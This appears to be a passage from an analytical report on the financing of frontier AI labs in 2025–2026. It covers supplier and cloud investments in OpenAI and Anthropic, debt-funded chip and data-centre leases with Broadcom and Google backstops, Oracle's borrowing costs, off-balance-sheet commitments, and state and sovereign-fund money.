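Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their terms. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its legal structure, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's compute contracts. A further agreement in April 2026 let OpenAI sell its products through rival clouds and capped the revenue share it pays Microsoft.

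Amazon also promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's next funding round, with $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions. In return, OpenAI added $100 billion to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic's listing forced it to publish contracts that OpenAI can still keep private, so its circular deals are the easiest to examine.

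Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic in instalments from 2023. By April 2026, that stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon then invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon now lists its total investment as $18 billion, which suggests that it has paid $5 billion of the promised sum of up to $20 billion.

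*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains from the filing that Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their other contracts, instead of being repaid in cash.

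Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, available until the end of 2030. Anthropic had used none of it by the end of June. Google can delay some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, all of which Anthropic says it has beaten so far. The offer also shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the listing, and Google was one of the seven buyers of those shares.

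In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed at the time to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, a commitment that has since grown to $44.9 billion.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, which helps to design Google's AI chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic can't draw any of this as cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period.

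It isn't obvious why a company with Anthropic's cash would pay 9% to put off its rent. The agreement dates from March, before the two largest share sales, so it may be insurance that Anthropic no longer needs.

### How much of the funding is circular?

Suppliers promised about two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion round and 22% of the money Anthropic raised in its listing. Their combined share was $106 billion of about $240 billion, or 44%.

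The circular share of the money looks smaller when what each cloud company has put into a lab is compared with what the lab has promised to spend with it, as the table does. The spending figures for Anthropic come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). They leave out the seven companies' private purchase in November because Anthropic has not published each company's share.

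| Investor and lab | Invested or promised | Lab's promised spending | Investment as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion, up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion | 16–30% |
| Google and Anthropic | About $10 billion in 2026, up to $20 billion more | $121.3 billion | 8–25% |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion | Up to 11% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $15 billion, up to $35 billion more | $138 billion | 11–36% |
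| Microsoft and OpenAI | $11.6 billion of $13 billion | $250 billion | About 5% |

Even if the cloud companies pay everything they have offered, the labs will have to find around two-thirds or more of each contract elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue is already well above its whole compute bill, so the money it pays Amazon and Google comes mainly from people who use its models. OpenAI is closer to the circular financing that critics describe, since its annualised third-quarter revenue was below its planned compute spending for 2026.

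The published record still has gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same set of notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

### What the critics find in Big Tech's accounts

Critics worry that the cloud companies have come to depend on the labs they fund. *Portents Of Doom* cites an estimate from the summer of 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about half of the $2.1 trillion that customers had promised to the four big cloud companies. The share was 43% at Google, 49% at Microsoft, 51% at Amazon and 54% at Oracle. In December, S&P Global put the two labs' combined share at 40% of $2.5 trillion. Both estimates imply that the labs had promised around $1 trillion, so the growth in the total seems to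 have come from other customers.

These are promises about future years, and the labs' share of today's cloud revenue is much smaller. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's annualised bill add up to about $90 billion. Amazon puts AWS's annualised revenue at $184 billion, Google Cloud's is about $123 billion, and Microsoft's Azure probably earns somewhat over $100 billion. Even if all the labs' spending went to these three, it would make up about a fifth of their combined cloud revenue. The labs' share of AI revenue alone must be much higher, but the cloud companies don't publish enough data to calculate it.

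Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, though Sean notes that it pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity. Such a commitment is worth only what the lab can pay. If investors stopped funding a lab that still depended on them, a cloud company that owned shares in the lab would lose both a customer and the value of those shares.

The other complaint is that some of the profits exist only on paper. When a lab sells new shares at a higher price, accounting rules generally require companies that own older shares to mark up those shares and report the increase as income, even though they receive no cash. According to an analysis by Baolian Wang quoted in *Portents Of Doom*, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of such income and similar items in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the combined earnings of the S&P 500, an index of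 large US companies, by about 12%.

Gains were even larger in the second quarter. Alphabet reported $99.0 billion from its stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion on these investments in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to its filing, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon's profit then fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier did not recur, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

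Paper gains can't pay for a data centre, but they may help indirectly if higher reported profits support a company's share price and make it cheaper to raise money, as Alphabet did in June. That help would disappear if a lab's valuation fell. Investors can ignore these gains by looking at operating profit or cash flow, so it's unclear how many misread the headline profits.

Anthropic's listing has made the gains easier to turn into cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes after the sale. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion, each close to its owner's planned capex for 2026. Their shares carry no votes but generally convert to ordinary shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. Neither company could sell so much quickly without pushing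 down the price, but over several years they could turn part of an $18 billion or $10 billion investment into a large sum for their own labs.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

Around 2000, telecom equipment makers lent money to their customers. Lucent, the largest in the United States, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a start-up that offered businesses wireless internet connections, to build a network largely with Lucent's equipment. Lucent stopped lending in early 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy that April. Lucent lost most of what it had lent, along with the future sales. Many similar customers failed in the wider telecom crash.

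Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent in a note to analysts in November 2025, saying that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase sales, that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it invested in raised most of their money from others. The claim about size is weaker now, because Nvidia has since promised $30 billion to OpenAI, on top of up to $10 billion for Anthropic. Together these equal nearly a fifth of its $216 billion revenue in the year to January 2026, which is not far below Lucent's proportion.

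The rest of the defence is stronger. Lucent generated little cash and had to borrow while it lent, whereas Nvidia had free cash flow of close to $100 billion that year. Nvidia could lose all $40 billion and remain very profitable, as long as its other customers kept buying. It also bought shares, so a lab in trouble owes it no interest and can't default on it. However, suppliers have separately guaranteed some debts for data centres, which is closer to what Lucent did. The telecom companies were building networks well ahead of the traffic, while Anthropic has been paying extra for compute because it can't get enough.

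Broadcom's notes are the closest match to Lucent's loans because Broadcom is lending a customer the money to rent Broadcom's equipment. But unlike Winstar, which borrowed from Lucent and had few other sources of money, Anthropic could pay the entire $42 billion from cash on hand.

Lucent's example is most worrying for a weaker lab. Suppliers tend to withdraw when a customer disappoints, just when it most needs them, and some of the new contracts allow this. Google can delay its money if Anthropic's revenue falls short, and Amazon can withhold its last $35 billion if OpenAI doesn't meet its conditions. A lab with slow adoption could then lose revenue and supplier funding in the same quarter. Anthropic could draw on its $249 billion while it looked for other investors, whereas OpenAI's latest $11 billion would cover about one quarter of its losses.

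## How is borrowed money used to build computing capacity for labs?

When a lab rents compute, another company first has to buy the chips and construct the buildings, usually borrowing much of the money. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

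Lenders are harder to persuade than shareholders because they don't share in a lab's success. A large enough potential return can justify buying shares in a lab that will probably fail. Someone who lends at 8.5% when government bonds pay 4.5% earns only four extra percentage points for the risk. If a default would wipe out the whole loan, the lender earns less on average than a bondholder once the chance of default exceeds about 3.7% a year. A lab that wants to borrow therefore needs either dependable revenue or a guarantor.

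### How Anthropic got $34.5 billion of chips

Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic traces one of these deals:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease more than 1 gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years.
2. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed to lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction.
3. The SPV buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic.
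4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
5. Broadcom, which sells the chips, provides a backstop for $30 billion of the debt. It promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

The special-purpose vehicle holds only the lease, the racks and the debt, so lenders know which payments and equipment they can claim. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it. Broadcom makes its sale without lending the buyer the money.

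The investors' claims fall into three groups, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B as an upper limit on what Broadcom's backstop is worth to lenders, because A2 investors also have an earlier place in the repayment queue. If they would have accepted 7% for that place without the backstop, the backstop saved 1.25 points and the earlier place accounts for the other 1.5.

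The gap also doesn't show how much investors would have lent without Broadcom. Repaying the full $34.5 billion over five years at 8.5% would cost about $8.8 billion a year, only $0.6 billion more than at 6%. Anthropic could have afforded that, but the deal included just $4.5 billion on those terms, and nobody knows what rate would have attracted another $30 billion. Broadcom probably did more to increase the size of the loan than to lower its interest rate.

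### Five data centres with Google behind the rent

The chips also need buildings and power. Epoch AI identifies about $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. At each site, a project company borrows, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

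The developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest for Lake Mariner. Fluidstack leases the buildings for an initial ten years and starts paying rent on each one when TeraWulf delivers it. Google's backstop also takes effect only on delivery. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support.

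Lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. That risk may help explain why they charge two points more than the A2 investors, even though Google has stronger credit than Broadcom. The lenders are also tied to one site for longer.

### What does the debt cost to repay?

Suppose the SPV repays its $34.5 billion in five equal annual payments at 6% interest. The 6% rate is close to the average across the three tranches if Treasury yields are about 4.5%.

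> yearly payment = $34.5 billion × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion

| Year | Debt at start | Interest | Debt repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $34.5 billion | $2.1 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 2 | $28.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 3 | $21.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 4 | $15.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 5 | $7.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.7 billion |

When Anthropic announced the buildout in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, so these payments would have taken more than 90% of it. They would take about 12% of its current annualised revenue of $68 billion.

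If all five data centres had Lake Mariner's interest rate and repaid their debt over ten years, their debt payments would add about $2.2 billion a year. Excluding electricity, chips and buildings together would then cost $10.4 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue at the time of the announcement.

Debt made the buildout possible by letting Anthropic pay rent on the chips over the five years after they arrive. Otherwise, someone would have had to find $34.5 billion before the chips could do any work. Spreading out the payments adds about $6.5 billion to the total. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at $9 billion, it would have had to pay most of the rent with shareholders' money or default.

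Debt is therefore a poor way to fund a lab through decades of slow adoption. Shareholders can wait for a profit, but the lab has to pay rent on leased chips from the start. It needs paying customers, though they can be a narrow group. Lenders don't require the lab to use the leased chips to serve those customers, but if Anthropic uses them for research, the revenue to pay the rent has to come from its other chips.

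*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the company's current annualised revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. Continued growth would cover the shortfall, and Anthropic has cash to get through a bad year.

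### Does Anthropic's case generalise?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. It considers Anthropic a good test of this because investors put together much of the money in early 2026, before the lab's revenue jumped.

The largest loan is a weaker example of financing without broad adoption revenue. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) dates the backstop agreement to 8 June 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion. The yearly payment of $8.2 billion was less than a fifth of that. Negotiations may have begun much earlier, but lenders could have asked for other terms if sales had stalled. If the early loans were mostly for data centres, those lenders had Google's backing for the rent.

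Anthropic's revenue grew faster than any other lab's. A similar loan to a lab whose sales stopped growing could have left the guarantor paying the rent. One success can show that lenders will sometimes fund a lab ahead of its revenue, but not how often they would be repaid.

A larger deal in October strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes another SPV that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom supports only the senior debt, which is about $43.5 billion according to Reuters, as cited in 황's *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원* (2026). That leaves about $19.5 billion, or 31% of the total, without Broadcom's support, compared with 13% in June. Lenders were becoming more willing to rely on Anthropic itself.

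They still wanted shareholders to take more of the risk. 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* links to an early-October report that the sale of $18 billion of junior debt would wait for Anthropic's stock-market listing. The more cash a lab raises from shareholders, the longer it can keep paying rent after a disappointment. If investors stopped buying labs' shares, the labs would probably find it harder to borrow too.

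Broadcom can't guarantee much more financing if it keeps backing the same share as in June. In its announcement that month, Broadcom (2026) said the platform was meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee $600 billion of that.

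Broadcom generated $18.8 billion of operating cash flow in the six months to early May. Its two backstops for Anthropic could already expose it to about $72.5 billion of losses, or nearly two years of cash flow at that rate. Campbell and Pau call the June deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar deals are for Nvidia, which has more money. 황 reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's has also warned about the risk if Broadcom takes on several large financings in quick succession.

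A fall in AI demand would hurt Broadcom in other ways at the same time. It has committed to $128.1 billion of purchases, almost all in 2027 and 2028, according to its quarterly filing, and its five largest end customers supply about 45% of its revenue. Its separate software business did make $5.6 billion in the quarter before central costs. Broadcom could probably survive one large default by Anthropic, but lenders shouldn't count on it to cover defaults across the industry.

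Google and Nvidia could guarantee more loans. In August, Nvidia announced a plan to raise over $500 billion with six financial firms, which would judge the value of the chips for themselves. If those firms become comfortable lending with only the chips as collateral, labs will depend less on guarantors.

The Information's sponsored article *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck* disagrees with Epoch AI, but the executives it quotes are more moderate. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, says that capital markets will always fund contracts with investment-grade customers, meaning those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Labs have no such rating. His comment fits Anthropic's experience, because guarantors with strong credit made most of the funding possible.

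Epoch AI is probably right about Anthropic for the next year or so. Its argument is much weaker for several more doublings of compute, or for a lab with large losses and less willing shareholders. OpenAI is closer to that description, and much of the borrowing on its behalf has gone through Oracle.

### Bonds and Oracle's rising costs

The largest technology companies borrow mostly by selling bonds in their own names. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Federal Reserve estimates that debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This debt's share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%.

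Demand for loans is likely to keep growing as spending exceeds cash flow. Morgan Stanley analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion on capex in 2027 and generate about $1 trillion of operating cash flow. Investors have so far bought the hyperscalers' bonds. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*, finds that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion plus €15 billion in the eight days from 29 October to 5 November.

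On bonds due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15% interest, Meta 7.35% and Oracle 8.65%. At these rates, Oracle pays $250 million more a year than Microsoft on every $10 billion it borrows.

Oracle has much less spare cash than its rivals and depends heavily on OpenAI. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating. FactSet attributes Oracle's growing debt to contracts to build capacity for OpenAI. Oracle has also signed leases of 15 to 19 years, and it would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. The lease payments total almost three times Oracle's planned capital spending for the financial year.

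The price of insurance against default has risen sharply. According to Moltzen, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost about $1 million up front plus $100,000 a year at the end of November, which averages $300,000 a year, or 3% of the insured amount. The same calculation gives 9.6% a year for CoreWeave and 1.3% for Nvidia. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, Oracle's 3% price corresponds to a default risk of roughly 5% a year. The actual risk is probably lower, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking it on.

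Oracle can still borrow. It sold bonds again in autumn 2026, although FactSet had expected in July that it would take on no more debt that calendar year. A higher interest rate also adds fairly little to the cost of compute. Paying 8.65% instead of 6.15% on a one-gigawatt, $38 billion data centre costs an extra $950 million a year. OpenAI paid roughly $13 billion per gigawatt in 2025, so the higher rate would raise that cost by about 7%.

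A refusal to lend would do far more damage than a rate increase of that size. Another downgrade would take Oracle's S&P rating below investment grade, and many bond funds have rules against buying debt rated that low. Oracle would then have to borrow from a smaller group of lenders just as it needed more money for OpenAI's capacity.

### Private credit and Meta's Louisiana campus

Much of the lending takes place outside the public bond market, including through private credit, which means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bondholders. There is often little public information about these deals, so the total debt is hard to measure.

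Apollo and Blackstone are among the largest managers of such funds. Apollo also owns Athene, an insurer that provides retirement savings products. Such insurers collect money now and pay it out over decades, so a long lease with steady rent can suit them. Apollo and Blackstone together manage roughly $2.4 trillion, but that includes many kinds of assets, from property to company shares. They would need many other lenders to help provide $690 billion for 20 gigawatts of computing capacity.

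Meta has used private credit to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The venture builds the campus with about $27 billion, mostly borrowed, and Meta rents it under leases it can choose not to renew after four years.

Bondholders need payments for much longer than four years, so Meta also guarantees part of the campus's value. For example, if it guaranteed $20 billion and left when the buildings were worth $12 billion, it would pay the $8 billion difference. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, put the maximum payment at $28 billion. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely.

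Meta also leaves the venture's debt off its balance sheet during construction, arguing that it doesn't control the activities that most affect the venture's results. Morgan Stanley warns that this judgement could change if Meta became more likely to pay on its guarantee. Meta's economic risk is much the same whether or not the debt is on its balance sheet, because it would have to keep paying rent or compensate the lenders for a loss in value.

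### What is in the $3 trillion off the balance sheet?

The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear as debt at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the companies' filings for dates around the end of June 2026:

| Commitment | Amount | When the companies pay |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Over many years, once the buildings or equipment are ready |
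| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | As suppliers deliver chips, energy and other goods |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Only after events such as a default or a fall in an asset's value |

The total, about $3.18 trillion, is close to the Federal Reserve's figure and to Morgan Stanley's separate count of $3.1 trillion. Microsoft has the most in future leases, at $329 billion, followed by Meta with $279 billion and Oracle with $261 billion.

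These sums are hard to compare with ordinary debt because they include payments due decades from now at full value. A lease that costs $10 billion a year for 15 years adds $150 billion to the total, but at a 7% interest rate it is equivalent to owing about $91 billion today. Adding the commitments to the industry's debt would also count some money twice. If a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre and repays it from Microsoft's rent, the combined figure would include both the loan and the rent that repays it.

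The purchase and supply contracts also cover more than AI; Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes payments for content. Most of the $3 trillion is for things large companies plan to buy, and it would become a serious problem mainly if they no longer wanted them.

Guarantees are about 4% of the total, but they matter most for labs with weak credit. In August, Nvidia promised up to $105 billion to support a campus in Ohio where OpenAI is to be the tenant. Broadcom's October deal adds about $43.5 billion. Including both deals, guarantees more than doubled in four months to roughly $264 billion.

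### Who loses if a lab defaults?

If Anthropic stops paying for its chips after two years, the SPV still owes $21.9 billion under the repayment schedule above. If the SPV has paid down all the tranches in proportion, it owes $19.0 billion to A1 and A2 investors and $2.9 billion to B investors.

Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. If it chooses a sale, the price determines who loses:

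| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | B investors lose | A1 and A2 investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Nothing | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $9.0 billion | $2.9 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $14.0 billion | $2.9 billion | Nothing |

The A1 and A2 investors lose money only if the sale falls short and Broadcom can't or won't meet its promise. Broadcom's agreement caps its total exposure at $29 billion, which is more than enough to cover the shortfall in this example.

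Rental rates and second-hand prices are still strong for Nvidia models launched three to six years ago, according to FactSet, although the investor Michael Burry has argued that chips are useful for only three or four years. But these prices come from a period of shortage. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, other labs and cloud companies would probably be selling chips too. Fewer companies can readily use TPUs than Nvidia's chips, which might push TPU prices down further.

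Google would lose money if it had to cover rent for data-centre space it didn't need. It could limit that loss by using the space itself or finding another tenant. Lenders would bear any losses that Google's rent promise didn't cover, and losses from buildings that a developer failed to finish.

Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of developers' debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, SPVs, private credit funds and utilities. That figure includes companies as safe as Microsoft, so a lab's default would endanger only part of it. Banks could still lose money indirectly if they had lent to a private credit fund that held too much of the riskier debt.

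## Could governments and sovereign wealth funds take over the bill?

Broadcom, Google and Nvidia have promised to cover lenders' losses on labs' chips and buildings, but each can pay only what its business can afford. The US government could promise much more, and it wouldn't need a profit. Anthropic's compute bill of about $40 billion a year is roughly 4% of what the United States spends on defence. So far, though, governments have mostly bought lab shares on the same terms as other investors, or paid for the chips, power and buildings around the labs.

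### How state money reaches AI

States have several ways to pay, and they usually announce far more than they have paid.

| Mechanism | Leading example | Paid or in force | Announced or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought by a state fund | MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investor | Stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, at undisclosed cost | Up to $10 billion a year, not all for labs |
| Public data centres | Jupiter, a European supercomputer in Germany | About €500 million | €200 billion under the EU's InvestAI programme |
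| Subsidies and tax breaks | Immediate US tax deductions for equipment | About $363 billion over ten years, by Congress's forecast for all industries | A 35% tax credit for AI data centres, which OpenAI requested |
| Government contracts | US Defense Department deals with four labs | Up to $800 million in total, depending on orders | |
| Loan guarantees | US guarantee for power lines in five states | $1.6 billion | A guarantee for labs' data centres |
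| Direct ownership | US government stake of about 10% in Intel | $8.9 billion, mostly from grants already promised | Stakes in OpenAI and other labs |

The tax break is probably the most valuable form of government support for AI. A company that buys $100 billion of servers in the United States can deduct the whole cost from that year's taxable profit. At a 21% tax rate, this saves $21 billion that year. The ordinary schedule would save $4.2 billion in the first year and the rest over the next five. The company pays more tax later, so the government has in effect lent it $16.8 billion without interest. A lab that rents its chips and makes no profit gets none of this directly, although its cloud supplier may pass on some of the saving by charging lower rents.

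Contracts bring in the least. Even if the Defense Department spent the full $800 million, it would cover about one week of Anthropic's compute.

### What the Gulf funds have bought

Abu Dhabi created MGX with the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the technology group G42 as founding partners. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX co-led the early-2026 rounds at Anthropic and OpenAI, joined xAI's, and bought more Anthropic shares in the November listing. MGX hasn't published how much it paid.

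MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion of commitments, which it can call on as it finds investments. Not all of this is state money. 卜 reports in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* that the backers include pension funds and other large institutions from around the world, and that MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year. If Anthropic received the full $10 billion, it would cover a quarter of the company's current compute bill.

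By Anthropic's close on 19 November, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its stake. A spokesperson said that buying in several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive. MGX therefore appears to care about returns much as other shareholders do, so a collapse in lab valuations would presumably deter it too.

However, a state fund can be more patient. In the earlier example of a lab that might become worth $10 trillion, an investor who wants 10% a year and has to wait 20 years needs a 67% chance of success to break even. A fund that accepts 5% a year needs only about 27%.

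Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and Arabic-language models. Woodward and Rogoyski put Humain's planned investment at over $100 billion for 2,200 megawatts of capacity. That is about $45 billion per gigawatt, which is realistic, but the investment is still only a plan. Humain's clearest payment to a frontier lab is the $3 billion it invested in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company.

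The Qatar Investment Authority has bought shares in Anthropic and xAI for undisclosed sums. In December 2025, its AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion data-centre venture with the asset manager Brookfield.

The largest reported figure for actual spending is the United Arab Emirates' $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since early 2024, or roughly $60 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's bill, but it covers all kinds of AI investment. Besides shares, the UAE secured a framework for a five-gigawatt campus with American chips, in return for accepting US export conditions and limits on working with China. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $190 billion. A state that is paying partly for access to technology may keep paying after a purely financial investor would stop.

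Gulf state funds manage roughly $5 trillion, but most of it is already in companies, property and bonds, which they would have to sell. The Saudi fund has also tied up a lot of money in building projects at home. 卜's article links to a May 2026 report that an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund had sold billions of dollars of US shares. The report's headline suggested that the fund needed cash.

### Europe and Japan are buying something smaller

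InvestAI's €200 billion is a target for public and private money combined. The programme is meant to start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of that size costs $3–5 billion, so five would cost $15–25 billion. That is about what Anthropic spends on research compute in a year, if research takes half its compute bill. SpaceXAI already has around 550,000 chips at a single site.

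The AI company Mistral, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and MGX plan a campus in France of up to three gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. At Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $114 billion. Japan has committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) to Rapidus, a new chipmaker, and plans to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years, or roughly $1.3 billion a year, on a domestic AI model.

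Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state apart from the United States and China is credibly on a path to building frontier models independently. Besides money, a newcomer needs gigawatts of power, researchers whom the leading labs already employ, and know-how that it can't simply buy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programmes in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Much of what these governments spend on "sovereign" AI therefore becomes revenue for US chipmakers and cloud companies, which helps finance frontier AI development in the United States.

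### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. Lenders were wary because nobody knew how long AI data centres would stay useful. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she said a guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI borrow more.

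She withdrew the suggestion that night. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote in a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that government and industry should expand capacity together.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, answered the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Officials then said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

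Sacks's argument works well when one badly run lab fails, but it doesn't cover the case that matters most here, in which adoption is lower than hoped and all the labs run short of money at once.

Oracle's borrowing costs show roughly what a federal guarantee would do. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on Oracle's long-term bonds from 8.65% to 5%, the company would save $3.65 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Prices for insurance against default imply a default risk of about 5% a year. If 60% of the money were lost in a default, taxpayers could expect to lose about $3 billion a year, so most of the saving would come from moving the risk to them. US budget rules also require agencies to record the expected losses on a guarantee when they make it, so Congress couldn't treat it as free.

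Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks within two weeks to ask about any plans to prop up AI companies with public money (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She wrote again in January after seeing how much OpenAI paid its staff. Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes her calling tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" that shouldn't leave taxpayers with the risks while executives and investors get rich, so she was objecting to the terms more than to public support itself.

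The government could meet that objection by taking shares, as it did with Intel in August 2025. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* (2026) relays reports from June 2026 that the Trump administration was discussing stakes in OpenAI and other major labs before they went public. A 10% stake in OpenAI at its latest valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost $125 billion, about 14 times as much as the Intel stake. If the government received the shares as a gift or bought them from existing owners, OpenAI would get no new money.

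Chip suppliers and cloud companies have provided the sort of guarantee Friar had in mind, so labs have had less need to ask the government for one.

### China as a natural experiment

China is the closest case to a natural experiment in financing frontier AI without broad adoption revenue, because its labs earn far less than American ones and still produce models near the frontier. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

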